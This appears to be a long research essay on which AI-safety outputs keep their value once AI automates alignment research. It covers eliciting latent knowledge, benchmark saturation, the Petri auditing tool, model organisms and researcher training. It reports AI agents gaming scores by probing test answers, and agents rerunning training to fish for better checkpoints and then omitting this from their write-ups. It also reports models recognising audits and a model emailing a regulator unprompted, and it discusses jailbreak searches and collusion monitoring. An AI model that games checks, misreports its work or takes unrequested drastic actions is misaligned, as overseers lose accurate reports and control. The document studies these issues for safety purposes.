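There is less evidence that AI can develop this kind of theory. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, a theorist reported that models worked best as an improved search engine and were almost always useless for anything new. Asked about newer models, the theorist said it was too early to judge, though they were definitely better at what earlier models had done fairly well. This is one team's experience, and AI has improved quickly since, especially at mathematics that has already been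 stated precisely. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) describes a project by Resolution, an alignment research organisation, to encode the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka's work in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Resolution says the project supports future alignment research.

If AI is much better at precise problems than at vague ones, theorists could help most by turning vague agendas into definitions and conjectures. The experiments on human direction give Nesov's view mixed support. Detailed guidance didn't help agents raise their score on a test they were given, but it did help when they had to build the test themselves, which is closer to the situation in agent foundations.

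### What unfinished theory costs

In the discussion under *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie accepts that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI, but he guesses that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. It takes time away from safety work on existing models, or from policy and coordination. He also suspects motivated reasoning, because the argument gives people who enjoy theory a reason to carry on.

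The factor of ten is a guess, and a long window changes the comparison. Suppose that, even after the tenfold reduction, a year spent on a new training method would be worth five times as much as a year of unfinished theory. If agents would rediscover the method within days, its value could fall by much more than a further factor of five, and theory would be the better choice. Theory doesn't gain the same advantage over work on trusting the first automated researchers, because agents can't redo that work in time.

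Another participant asked whether Nesov's argument extends to extremely ambitious ideas, such as emulating a human brain without scanning one. Starting early saves almost nothing if the human contribution is negligible compared with the superintelligent work a project needs. The same could be true of parts of agent foundations, unless the early work changes what the AI looks for.

Segerie's more serious objection is that the early work might make later AI research worse. If agent foundations is misguided, giving it to AI could entrench bad ideas. For example, much of the older theory assumed that one could separate a system's way of making decisions from its picture of the world, but large language models don't have two such separate parts. An AI told to extend the older theory might produce many correct theorems about systems that nobody builds. Segerie suggests giving future AI less but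 better guidance, perhaps on research methods and ways to verify results.

### Whether anyone would pursue the agenda

A research agenda also needs someone to allocate computing power to it. Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that company leaders, or agents they defer to, will decide what the AI workforce studies. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, earlier work on it will probably be wasted. He concluded that researchers should focus on credibility and on reaching wide agreement about how their work would help. He acknowledged that agents might see the value of an unpopular idea and persuade the leaders.

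John Wentworth replied that company leaders matter much less than Jurkovic supposed. He argued that no company had a lasting lead and that companies soon sold access to models close to their best, so outside researchers could run the models on any agenda. In his view, these researchers mainly needed to learn how to use AI researchers productively.

Lucas Teixeira objected that companies do have an advantage in computing power, and that once AI can automate research, they may use more of that power themselves and leave outsiders unable to compete. Wentworth answered that at least five companies had plenty of computing power, and outsiders would have access as long as one of them kept selling it. He also doubted that computing power would be the bottleneck in alignment research. His answer is most convincing for theory, which needs few large experiments, but it also applies to small empirical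 projects such as the weak-to-strong experiment, which many outside groups could afford.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that companies will keep selling their best models. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, suggested that companies might all stop selling models above about the same level of ability. A model that was very useful for cyberattacks could bring lawsuits and political pressure. If a model could easily start profitable businesses, its developer might prefer to own those businesses. Companies could also sell only to large, wealthy customers. A year after this exchange, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. The model's hacking ability was a central concern.

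Ruthenis added that even a short delay could matter if progress accelerates, because a model 90 days behind the best might then trail it by as much as GPT-2 trailed GPT-4. He wanted a safety-minded organisation to arrange early access for a varied group of trusted researchers. If a long window came from a deliberate slowdown, delays would do less harm, because models would improve only a little in 90 days. But a long window wouldn't help outsiders whom the companies never allowed to use the best models. They would depend on company leaders, as Jurkovic expects.

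### Noticing a bad framing

A long window gives people time to abandon a bad framing, but they have to notice that it is bad. Suppose researchers have a chance $h$ of noticing in any given year. Over $T$ years, the chance that they notice is

$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

If $h$ is 10%, the chance of exposing the mistake is 19% over two years and 65% over ten. If $h$ is 1%, the chance is less than 10% even over ten years. Two years in which people actively question their assumptions would then be about twice as likely to expose the mistake as ten years in which hardly anyone does.

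One version of a proposal for what goals to give a powerful AI had a flaw that nobody noticed for many years. Under the proposal, called "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI would do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In the flawed version, delegates representing each person settle disagreements by bargaining in an imaginary parliament, but the bargaining rules gave extra influence to anyone who wanted to hurt other people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the parliament for one person choosing between ethical theories. The rules weren't a problem there, because ethical theories rarely demand that other theories suffer. They became dangerous when the parliament represented billions of people, some of whom do want to hurt others.

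More experiments within a framing may not reveal this kind of mistake. An AI could have spent years making the parliament bargain more efficiently without asking who gained from its rules. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly converged on the dominant published methods, so automated researchers may be especially likely to miss such mistakes if they all read the same literature.

Competing agendas are worth writing down even if most of them are wrong. An agent that knows two ways of stating a problem can look for cases where they conflict, and a conflict gives people something specific to investigate. A short, clear account of an alternative might be enough, without decades of theory behind it. Such an account would also be less likely to entrench the alternative than an order to pursue it.

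### From hidden knowledge to a score

The problem that Wen and colleagues gave their agents has roots in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a theoretical report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). They imagined training a model to predict what cameras would show in the future. Some disastrous futures would look fine on camera because someone had tampered with the camera. The model might "know" about the tampering even though its predictions of the video didn't show it. They asked how people could train the model to report it.

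The three worked with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded. ARC described their main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard. They had framed the problem but not solved it, and others soon took it up. The open research group EleutherAI started a project on it, and the group's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains why simply asking a model what it thinks may not be enough. In December 2022, Collin Burns and three colleagues published a method called contrast-consistent search, which looks inside a model for a signal that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, without labels marking which is true.

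Burns then worked on a related problem at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) posed the weak-to-strong problem, in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and introduced the score for measuring results on it. They described the setup as a general way to study problems like eliciting latent knowledge experimentally. The setup resembled "sandwiching", Cotra's earlier proposal to test oversight methods on people who know less than the model and have experts check the results.

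The new framing made progress measurable. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered roughly half of the performance gap. In the hardest version of that test, training that reinforced the strong model's own confident answers raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues published their code, and others developed theory and new training methods. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites several of these follow-ups alongside the original report on latent knowledge.

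Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike worked on the OpenAI paper and were later among the researchers who gave the problem to AI agents. The framing therefore had the support Jurkovic considers necessary, from people who could provide computing power for work on it.

The agents quickly surpassed the published methods that people had tuned for comparison, but some of the ideas behind those methods were still useful to them. One agent applied contrast-consistent search to the strong model and gave more weight to training examples on which the result agreed with the weak teacher. Its method, which included several other steps, scored 0.93. The framing of the problem also stayed almost the same, but it isn't a representative framing, because Anthropic chose the problem for being unusually easy to automate.

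The framing's purpose mattered as much as its score. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents worked out test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. These tricks could raise the score without showing anything about how a weak supervisor can guide a stronger model. The researchers hadn't predicted any of them but recognised them as cheating because they knew what the experiment was for.

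An agent could also reach a perfect score without solving two problems that Burns and colleagues had described. First, a superhuman model trained on human writing may be very good at imitating human mistakes, so it could learn to repeat its supervisors' beliefs instead of using its own knowledge. The strong models in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating weak models. Second, some of the test questions may have appeared in the models' training data, which could make the models' knowledge of the answers easier to bring out than knowledge no human has written down.

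Automated researchers now work on a measurable version of Christiano and colleagues' question about how to elicit latent knowledge, but they still largely can't address the original question. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, including Kirchner, still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the hard-to-supervise tasks that their benchmark-based approach doesn't cover.

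## Evaluations, research tools and codebases

Human alignment researchers also produce things that automated researchers can use directly, such as benchmarks, auditing tools, software for running tests, deliberately misaligned models, and the code behind ordinary papers. Most of this is software, which AI is making easier to write. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Africa predicted that within 6 to 12 months AI would do nearly all the well-specified engineering in alignment research, such as implementing a method from a paper or running a set of tests on a new model. He advised against hiring or funding people mainly for such work.

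If he is right, code that is valuable only because it already exists will have almost no residual value in a long window. But a test is useful only if its results mean what people think they mean, and gathering evidence for that usually takes longer than writing the code. Many tests also stop being informative within a year or two.

### How quickly benchmarks fill up

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once the best models all score near the top, it can no longer distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation. Two very hard benchmarks have recently gone from scores near zero to saturation. One is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its top tier, which consists of research-level mathematics problems. The other is ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal.

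| Benchmark | Date | Leading score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% |
| | Late 2025 | 13% |
| | March 2026 | 37.5% |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% (revised problem set) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% (standard set-up) |
| | November 2026 | 100% (adapted set-up) |

Africa cited the March figure for FrontierMath as evidence of how well AI handled open-ended technical work, but that figure was out of date within six months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the September figure, for the OpenAI model of that name. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that a later version was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

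ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the September model, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on the test organiser's standard set-up. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer model needed a special set-up to score 100% in November. It scored about 70% on the standard one.

Leaked answers don't seem to explain the early progress on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems because it funded the benchmark, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%).

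Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 language benchmarks. They take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, and divide it by the approximate standard error of that gap:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

The index $S$ is near 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart. On a test of 400 questions, $S$ is about 0.90 if the top five models score between 95% and 97%, and about 0.18 if they score between 50% and 70%.

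By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation. The proportion was 43% among benchmarks under two years old and 55% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private questions did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private ones. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI as an example. In December 2026, the winning entry in the competition on ARC-AGI's second version scored 91%, up from 24% a year earlier.

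If AI can safely do alignment research for a long time, a benchmark built now to compare the most capable models will probably saturate early in that period. It may still be worth building for the year in which it works.

### Whether safety tests age in the same way

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure skill, so models approach the maximum score as they improve, much as they do on mathematics tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but noze reports that it scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have learned about the old vulnerabilities in training, or the new ones may be harder to exploit. Someone had to build the second test to check how much the first score depended on known vulnerabilities.

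Tests of whether a model behaves safely can stay useful for longer. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, compares successive models on the same combinations of task and agent software. Its counts imply that Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least once in four runs on 56% of 719 combinations, and Opus 4.8 on 25%. That is a large improvement, but it leaves plenty of room for the test to measure further progress. OpenAI's models improved less on the hardest cases. On combinations where both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6-Sol, failed at least once, the average share of failed runs fell only from 93.6% to 89.0%.

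Safety tests can also stop detecting a problem that remains. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that get harmful content out of Google's open Gemma models. The search succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Each model had only three runs, so the ranking is tentative. But prompts that had worked on earlier generations worked on Gemma 4 only 1.4–2.8% of the time. A developer who only reran the old prompts could think Gemma 4 several times safer than it was.

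A high score on a safety benchmark is harder to interpret than one on a mathematics benchmark, which at least shows that the model can solve those problems. The safety score could mean that the model is safe, that its developer has fixed those particular cases, or that the model recognised the test and behaved well for it.

### Petri and models that recognise tests

Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used, avoids some of these problems because it has no fixed questions. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and an AI auditor acts it out with the model being tested. Anthropic says that testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work. When a scenario stops working, researchers can write another, and they can swap in a better auditor when one exists.

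Anthropic has already replaced large parts of Petri, which it released in October 2025. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) added 70 scenarios in January, for a total of 181. The third version came out in May, when Anthropic gave the project to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic wanted people across the industry to see Petri's results as neutral. Rewriting a tool's code would not by itself make it independent.

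The biggest threat to Petri's usefulness is that models can distinguish its simulated scenarios from real use. For the second version, Anthropic's researchers rewrote scenarios by hand and added an AI check that sends implausible messages back to the auditor to revise. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure. They showed a model one transcript of an audit and one of real use, and asked it which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time, Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. These figures probably exaggerate how often models recognize an audit in practice, because a model may notice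 more when asked to compare transcripts than when working on a task.

They then had the auditor draft several versions of each message, and the tested model criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic. The audits' success rate rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 7% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for GPT-5.5. More computing power produced more realistic audits, so AI labour can do much of this maintenance. However, the tested model is helping to make its own test more convincing, and a scheming model could deliberately give bad advice.

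Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 behaved worse in the more realistic audits than in the standard ones, while GPT-5.5 behaved better. Sonnet was more willing to go along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. GPT-5.5's worst scores in the standard audits came largely from drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it had evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to contact. The realistic audits never combined these conditions. The standard audits may therefore have missed problems in some models and exaggerated them in another.

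### Inspect and ordinary research code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, in May 2024. Inspect can run tasks with many steps, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion library contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said that Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect.

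The institute spent two years building the larger system around Inspect, including sandboxes for untrusted code and tools to record and control calls to AI companies' models. AI agents could probably write similar software much faster now, although there doesn't seem to be a published test of how fast. They could also keep it working when companies change their APIs, a common reason such tools break.

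Much of Inspect's value comes from how many groups use it. One group can run a test another wrote and get a log in the same format. If AI could safely do alignment research for a long time, everyone would have time to switch to a better tool, and AI could convert the old tests. The common format may save researchers a lot of work in the next few years but have little effect on where the field ends up.

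The software that isolates an agent from the outside world is a more important exception. A mistake in it could let an untrusted agent reach systems it shouldn't have access to, whereas a mistake in ordinary analysis code might ruin an experiment. People need to have tested this software before the first automated researchers start work, and it would be unwise to have those agents write it without independent checks.

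Most code from individual papers is useful mainly as an exact record of what the researchers did, which helps others find mistakes. A later AI agent could write the code again from the description of the method. Tools that other projects depend on are worth more, because a delay to the tool also delays those projects.

### Deliberately misaligned models

Researchers use model organisms to test methods on problems whose answers they already know. For example, they can train a model to pursue a hidden goal, then see whether another team can find it. Without such a model, a failed search might mean either that the method is poor or that there was nothing to find.

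Training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it can take less than an hour on a single chip if an existing recipe works. The trained model becomes less useful as newer systems get better at hiding what they are doing. Researchers can run the recipe again on a newer model, but they also need to know whether a model deliberately trained to misbehave resembles one that came to misbehave by accident. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expects many projects of this kind to be harder to automate than typical capabilities research, because their purpose is to produce insight.

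Older models can also serve as test subjects without any special training. When Anthropic's researchers draft a Petri scenario, they sometimes try it on a model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more likely than its successors to misbehave when given the chance. If even the older model behaves well, the scenario may not offer enough temptation to be a useful test.

### Checking what a test measures

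The slow part of making a safety test is often finding people who can agree on the right answers. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. His team held training sessions and group discussions, then ran several rounds of labelling, and he found it extremely hard to schedule these with the experts. AI could have written the scoring program in minutes, but that would not have shortened the work with the experts.

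Agreement between experts isn't enough either, because they can all agree on labels for the wrong thing. Some of the developers also thought disagreement was a real feature of safety, since people in different cultures object to different stereotypes. In that case, a test that keeps only the examples everyone agrees on leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. A hate-speech test can also go out of date as people invent new insults, even if no model has ever seen its questions.

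AI can do some of this checking, but someone still has to check the AI. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand to choose a judge for their audits. They found that an AI judge agreed with people more when it scored one quality at a time than when it scored them all at once, as Petri's judge normally does. Labelling that many transcripts isn't a huge job, so such checks may not delay automated research for long.

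Mistakes about what a score means can be large. The first version of the Gemma study counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The revised version reports that this overstated harmful replies by 2 to 3 times in the main search, and by 6 to 16 times for prompts reused on another generation. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, which would have looked like better behaviour from the scores alone. By reading transcripts, the researchers found that some models had apparently missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was now less obvious.

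Africa thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck on this kind of judgement. One of his examples is defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to be confident that a test for it measures the right thing. AI can suggest 20 definitions, but he doubted it could pick the right one within 18 months. He admitted that he had little quantitative evidence for this, and AI's progress in mathematics since then is a reason to treat the forecast as uncertain.

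A carefully validated benchmark has little value if nobody uses it, whether or not AI can safely do alignment research for a long time. Li, Tang and colleagues found in interviews that developers often didn't know whether anyone used their tests. Those in industry said they relied on their own red-teaming, usage logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. The field also has no agreed way to mark a test as out of date. Five interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

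### Records of earlier models

Old test results can be useful even after a test is saturated, when its scores no longer separate the leading models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether one can estimate a model's capability from how it solves problems that every leading model gets right. An AI judge reads pairs of correct solutions, one from the new model and one from an earlier model of known ability, and estimates which model is more capable. These comparisons predicted performance on harder problems with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

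The method needs full transcripts from the earlier models. When the experimenters removed the models' reasoning, the error roughly tripled or quadrupled in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies often keep the reasoning of their best models private, so the experimenters mostly had to use open models for the recent periods. The method also failed at some important moments. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked through problems at length before answering. In mathematics and science, the comparisons failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods.

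A private model can't be rerun once its developer deletes it, while an open model remains available as long as someone keeps a copy. Deletion would also limit comparisons made with Petri, which Anthropic has used on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri's scenarios, auditors and judges have changed over that period, and its scores mean little unless compared with others from the same version. Comparing generations fairly therefore requires rerunning the old models. Researchers today can save the models and complete transcripts with few resources, and AI researchers couldn't recreate them later, however much time they had.

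### What to postpone and what to build now

Some safety researchers advise delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI can do more of the work. A team with a project that would take six months to a year can write a detailed proposal, then work on something else. In one example, a large project would take seven months if the team started it immediately. The team instead completes ten small projects in six months, then the large one in two, finishing it only a month later.

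The example assumes that AI will make the large project 3.5 times faster after six months. If AI only doubles the speed, the project finishes two and a half months late, but the delay may still be worthwhile. It isn't worthwhile if other teams are waiting for the result. This mostly happens with projects that make a lot of later work possible, such as ControlArena, the UK AI Security Institute's environment for testing ways to control untrusted AI.

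Hobbhahn also suggests that researchers write proposals for AI to carry out later, especially for work that many agents can do in parallel. But he wants people to start building automated pipelines now, so that each new model improves safety on the day it arrives. One of his examples is a pipeline for trusted monitors, models that developers trust enough to watch other models. Before the new model arrives, people prepare tests for collusion, deliberate underperformance and serious misalignment, as well as automated procedures for attacking systems and writing new tests. Once the model passes the tests, or an already trusted model can monitor it, developers use it in those procedures.

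He cares more about doing the work in the right order than about whether it lasts. For example, he thinks developers should be able to detect or reduce a model's awareness of being tested before they rely on its alignment test results. He expects AIs as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but he still wants a head start of at least a few months so that each AI can immediately help make the next one safer. Pipelines therefore have little residual value in the strict sense, but they could make a safe window more likely.

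A forecast from January 2026 gives another reason to prepare. It rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors that affect how much AI can speed them up. Capabilities research averages 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21, so the forecast predicts that most capabilities areas will reach a tenfold speed-up first. The ratings combine the judgements of one person and several chatbots, and the results are sensitive to how the factors are weighted.

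The largest disadvantage for safety research is that its feedback is less clear. The five safety areas average 3.4 on this factor, while the capabilities areas average 7.5. If better tests eliminated that difference, the overall average for safety would rise to about 6.4, nearly level with capabilities. The forecast therefore recommends building benchmarks and model organisms now, as well as writing detailed proposals and publishing failed experiments. Poor tests could raise the feedback score without improving safety, since agents would make fast progress on the wrong thing. Which research speeds up first matters less in a long window, because safety research has time to catch up, unless faster progress in capabilities ends the window.

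## Trained researchers

People learn from working on a research project, even if AI could rewrite its code in an afternoon. The multiplicative model in Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* treats human understanding as a multiplier on AI output. One reader asked whether this meant that current safety research is more about training researchers than about the knowledge they produce. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he hadn't meant that, but that it was a valid reading and both purposes seemed significant to him.

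Once AI runs the experiments, trained people can still choose which questions to study, notice when a result is misleading, decide when the evidence is good enough to act on, and advise the people in charge. Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with AI researchers suggested that some of this work, such as forming hypotheses and planning research, was vital but took relatively little of a project's time.

Suppose that judgement of this kind takes a share $j$ of the time a person now spends on a project, and that checking the AI's work adds a further share $c$. If AI does everything else, one person can run

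$$\frac{1}{j+c}$$

times as many projects as before. With $j$ at 10% and no checking, that is ten times as many. If checking takes another 40%, it is only twice as many. A good supervisor's judgement could therefore affect much more research than it does now, but the gain depends heavily on how long AI's work takes to check.

### Learning to judge research by doing it

The main argument for training people now is that they need to practise research to recognise good research when an AI produces it. DiGiovanni, in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, credits this argument to Paul Christiano and John Wentworth. He also credits Christiano with the point that doing the work shows decision-makers how hard the problem is, which they need to know before deciding whether to deploy an AI at all.

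Wentworth objects to training on human ratings because raters reward work that has no faults they can see. The same problem could make good alignment research hard to recognize. Someone who has never run an experiment on deception will know few of the ways one can go wrong, so a polished but worthless paper may look to them much like a good one. A researcher who once spent a month on an exciting result that turned out to be a bug will at least know where to look for faults.

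This is plausible, but people can often judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Nobody needs research experience to see that a trained model failed a hidden test. Experience also has limits. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, experts both wrote and reviewed the training recipes, yet on three of the seven failures no human recipe passed the tests. They were evidently not very good at telling from a written description whether a method would work.

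Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people judge a finished experiment, which is a different skill. It would be fairly easy to test. Experimenters could plant errors in AI-written papers and ask people who have done similar research, people who have only read about it, and an AI reviewer to find them. If the experienced people found no more errors than those who had only read about the research, the case for research as training would be much weaker.

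### When Epoch AI tried to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested how well models do its own staff's work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

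On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference may be the most worrying result for automated alignment research, because people who can't read everything AI writes will be tempted to have another AI decide what is worth reading. A judge that favours AI writing would reject the better human paper, and people would notice only if they compared the two papers themselves. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that people can't trust one AI judge, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, on its own.

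*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round that Epoch ran in October. Each of six models got 11 tasks, its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

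A supervisor would have to catch mistakes like one Astra made in a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who had run a few such experiments would probably have asked why so many answers were missing, but a reader who saw only the finding might have believed it.

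Epoch found something similar when it asked agents to invent a training method. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with a human-designed method that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper neither agent had seen. After an adjustment for training speed, the better agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods.

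Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote in its records that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes $c$ large in the formula above.

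Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, beat every human idea they were compared with. The results differ partly because Chen and colleagues used ideas that people wrote in a day without testing them, while Epoch used a method that had already worked well enough to publish. Both results are consistent with AI being better than most people's first guesses but worse than a successful research project.

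### Why these results may not last

Hong and colleagues point out that a model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to replacing a researcher. A person would still have to find and fix the remaining mistakes. But this also means that AI could replace researchers suddenly, because a model that scores 95% still needs a supervisor and a slightly better one may not.

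Scores are rising quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, the best result went from 65% to 82% in less than a month, though OpenAI's newer model did no better than its older one. Clark reports in Import AI that AI systems' success rate on a test of real freelance projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, even though their agents failed.

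The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will always seem to fail at everything, however much of the original work it has taken over.

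The tests have other limits as evidence about alignment researchers. Epoch mostly studies AI rather than trying to align it, and its tasks include graphic design. Its employees can ask a colleague what an instruction means or show someone a draft, which the models in October couldn't do. The results are good evidence that in late 2026 a leading model working alone still needs someone to judge whether its research is good, but they are little evidence of whether a leading model will need that in 2028.

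### Which judgements AI could take over

AI will probably learn to catch ordinary experimental mistakes before it learns the other kinds of judgement. A missing answer has a definite cause, so developers can plant thousands of similar faults in finished projects and train a model to find them. People could practise on the same faults, so a long window would give them time to learn this skill too. Faults that nobody knows to plant will be harder to catch. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining gaps in the models' abilities are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. That would also make it harder to teach people to look for them.

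The skill of choosing questions is a less clear case. In October, Epoch's models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Meta's agents had a similar weakness, and built much better tests when people told them in detail what to test. People usually learn whether a question was worth asking only after months or years, but automated experiments could shorten that a lot. A newcomer with a team of agents might see a hundred ideas succeed or fail in the time it once took to test three. In a ten-year window, people could probably learn from scratch how to choose questions, if AI hadn't already become better at it.

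AI could fairly soon learn part of the skill of deciding when evidence is sufficient. In a further trial, Owen and Bye tested Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. The model tried to implement the published method, then abandoned it after several negative experiments. The method works, so the model gave up too early. Developers can train on cases like this because the right answer is known.

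When people decide whether an AI is safe enough to deploy, they have no known answer to check their decision against. If nothing bad happens, the decision may have been right or merely lucky, so a person could make these decisions for ten years without getting much better at them. An AI might be better at them, but people would need a reason to trust its verdict on other AIs, or on itself. This judgement seems the most likely to stay with people for a long time.

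Advising the people in charge depends on trust as well as knowledge. A company leader who has worked with a researcher for five years knows which of that researcher's warnings turned out to be justified. The leader will hear conflicting advice. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, notes that some observers expect automated research to speed up AI rapidly and weaken people's ability to understand and control it, while others see automated research as a mundane extension of existing software. New advisers could earn trust during a long window. But if the window is long only because leaders choose to slow down, those leaders have to trust their advisers before they make that choice.

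### Whether supervision stays a bottleneck

The reader who disagreed with Gietelink Oldenziel expected supervisory skill to be a bottleneck only briefly, and preferred work on oversight methods because it would help with everyone's research problems. If AI labour is divided equally between ten problems, a year of study that raises output on one of them by 50% raises total output by 5%, while an oversight method that raises output on all ten by 10% raises the total by 10%. Developers can also copy a method to every project at once, whereas a trained researcher can supervise only so much and may resign. On these numbers, the reader is right to prefer oversight methods, and their advantage grows if AIs soon learn to supervise themselves.

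The dispute then turned to how to tell whether an oversight method worked. Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that anyone could show that a more powerful model carried the same risk of catastrophe, since experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from 99% to 0.0001%. The reader answered that experts would disagree much less about a particular model in a particular deployment after thorough testing. The reader added that if the probabilities were still a problem, one could ask whether two plans worried the safety team equally.

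That answer is sensible in practice, but it relies on the safety team's own reaction as the measure, and a team might be equally calm about two plans because it understands neither. Researchers also need experts to develop oversight methods, because someone has to know the right answers to test whether a method helps non-experts find them. So the work the reader prefers still requires people with research judgement, though perhaps far fewer than the multiplicative model suggests.

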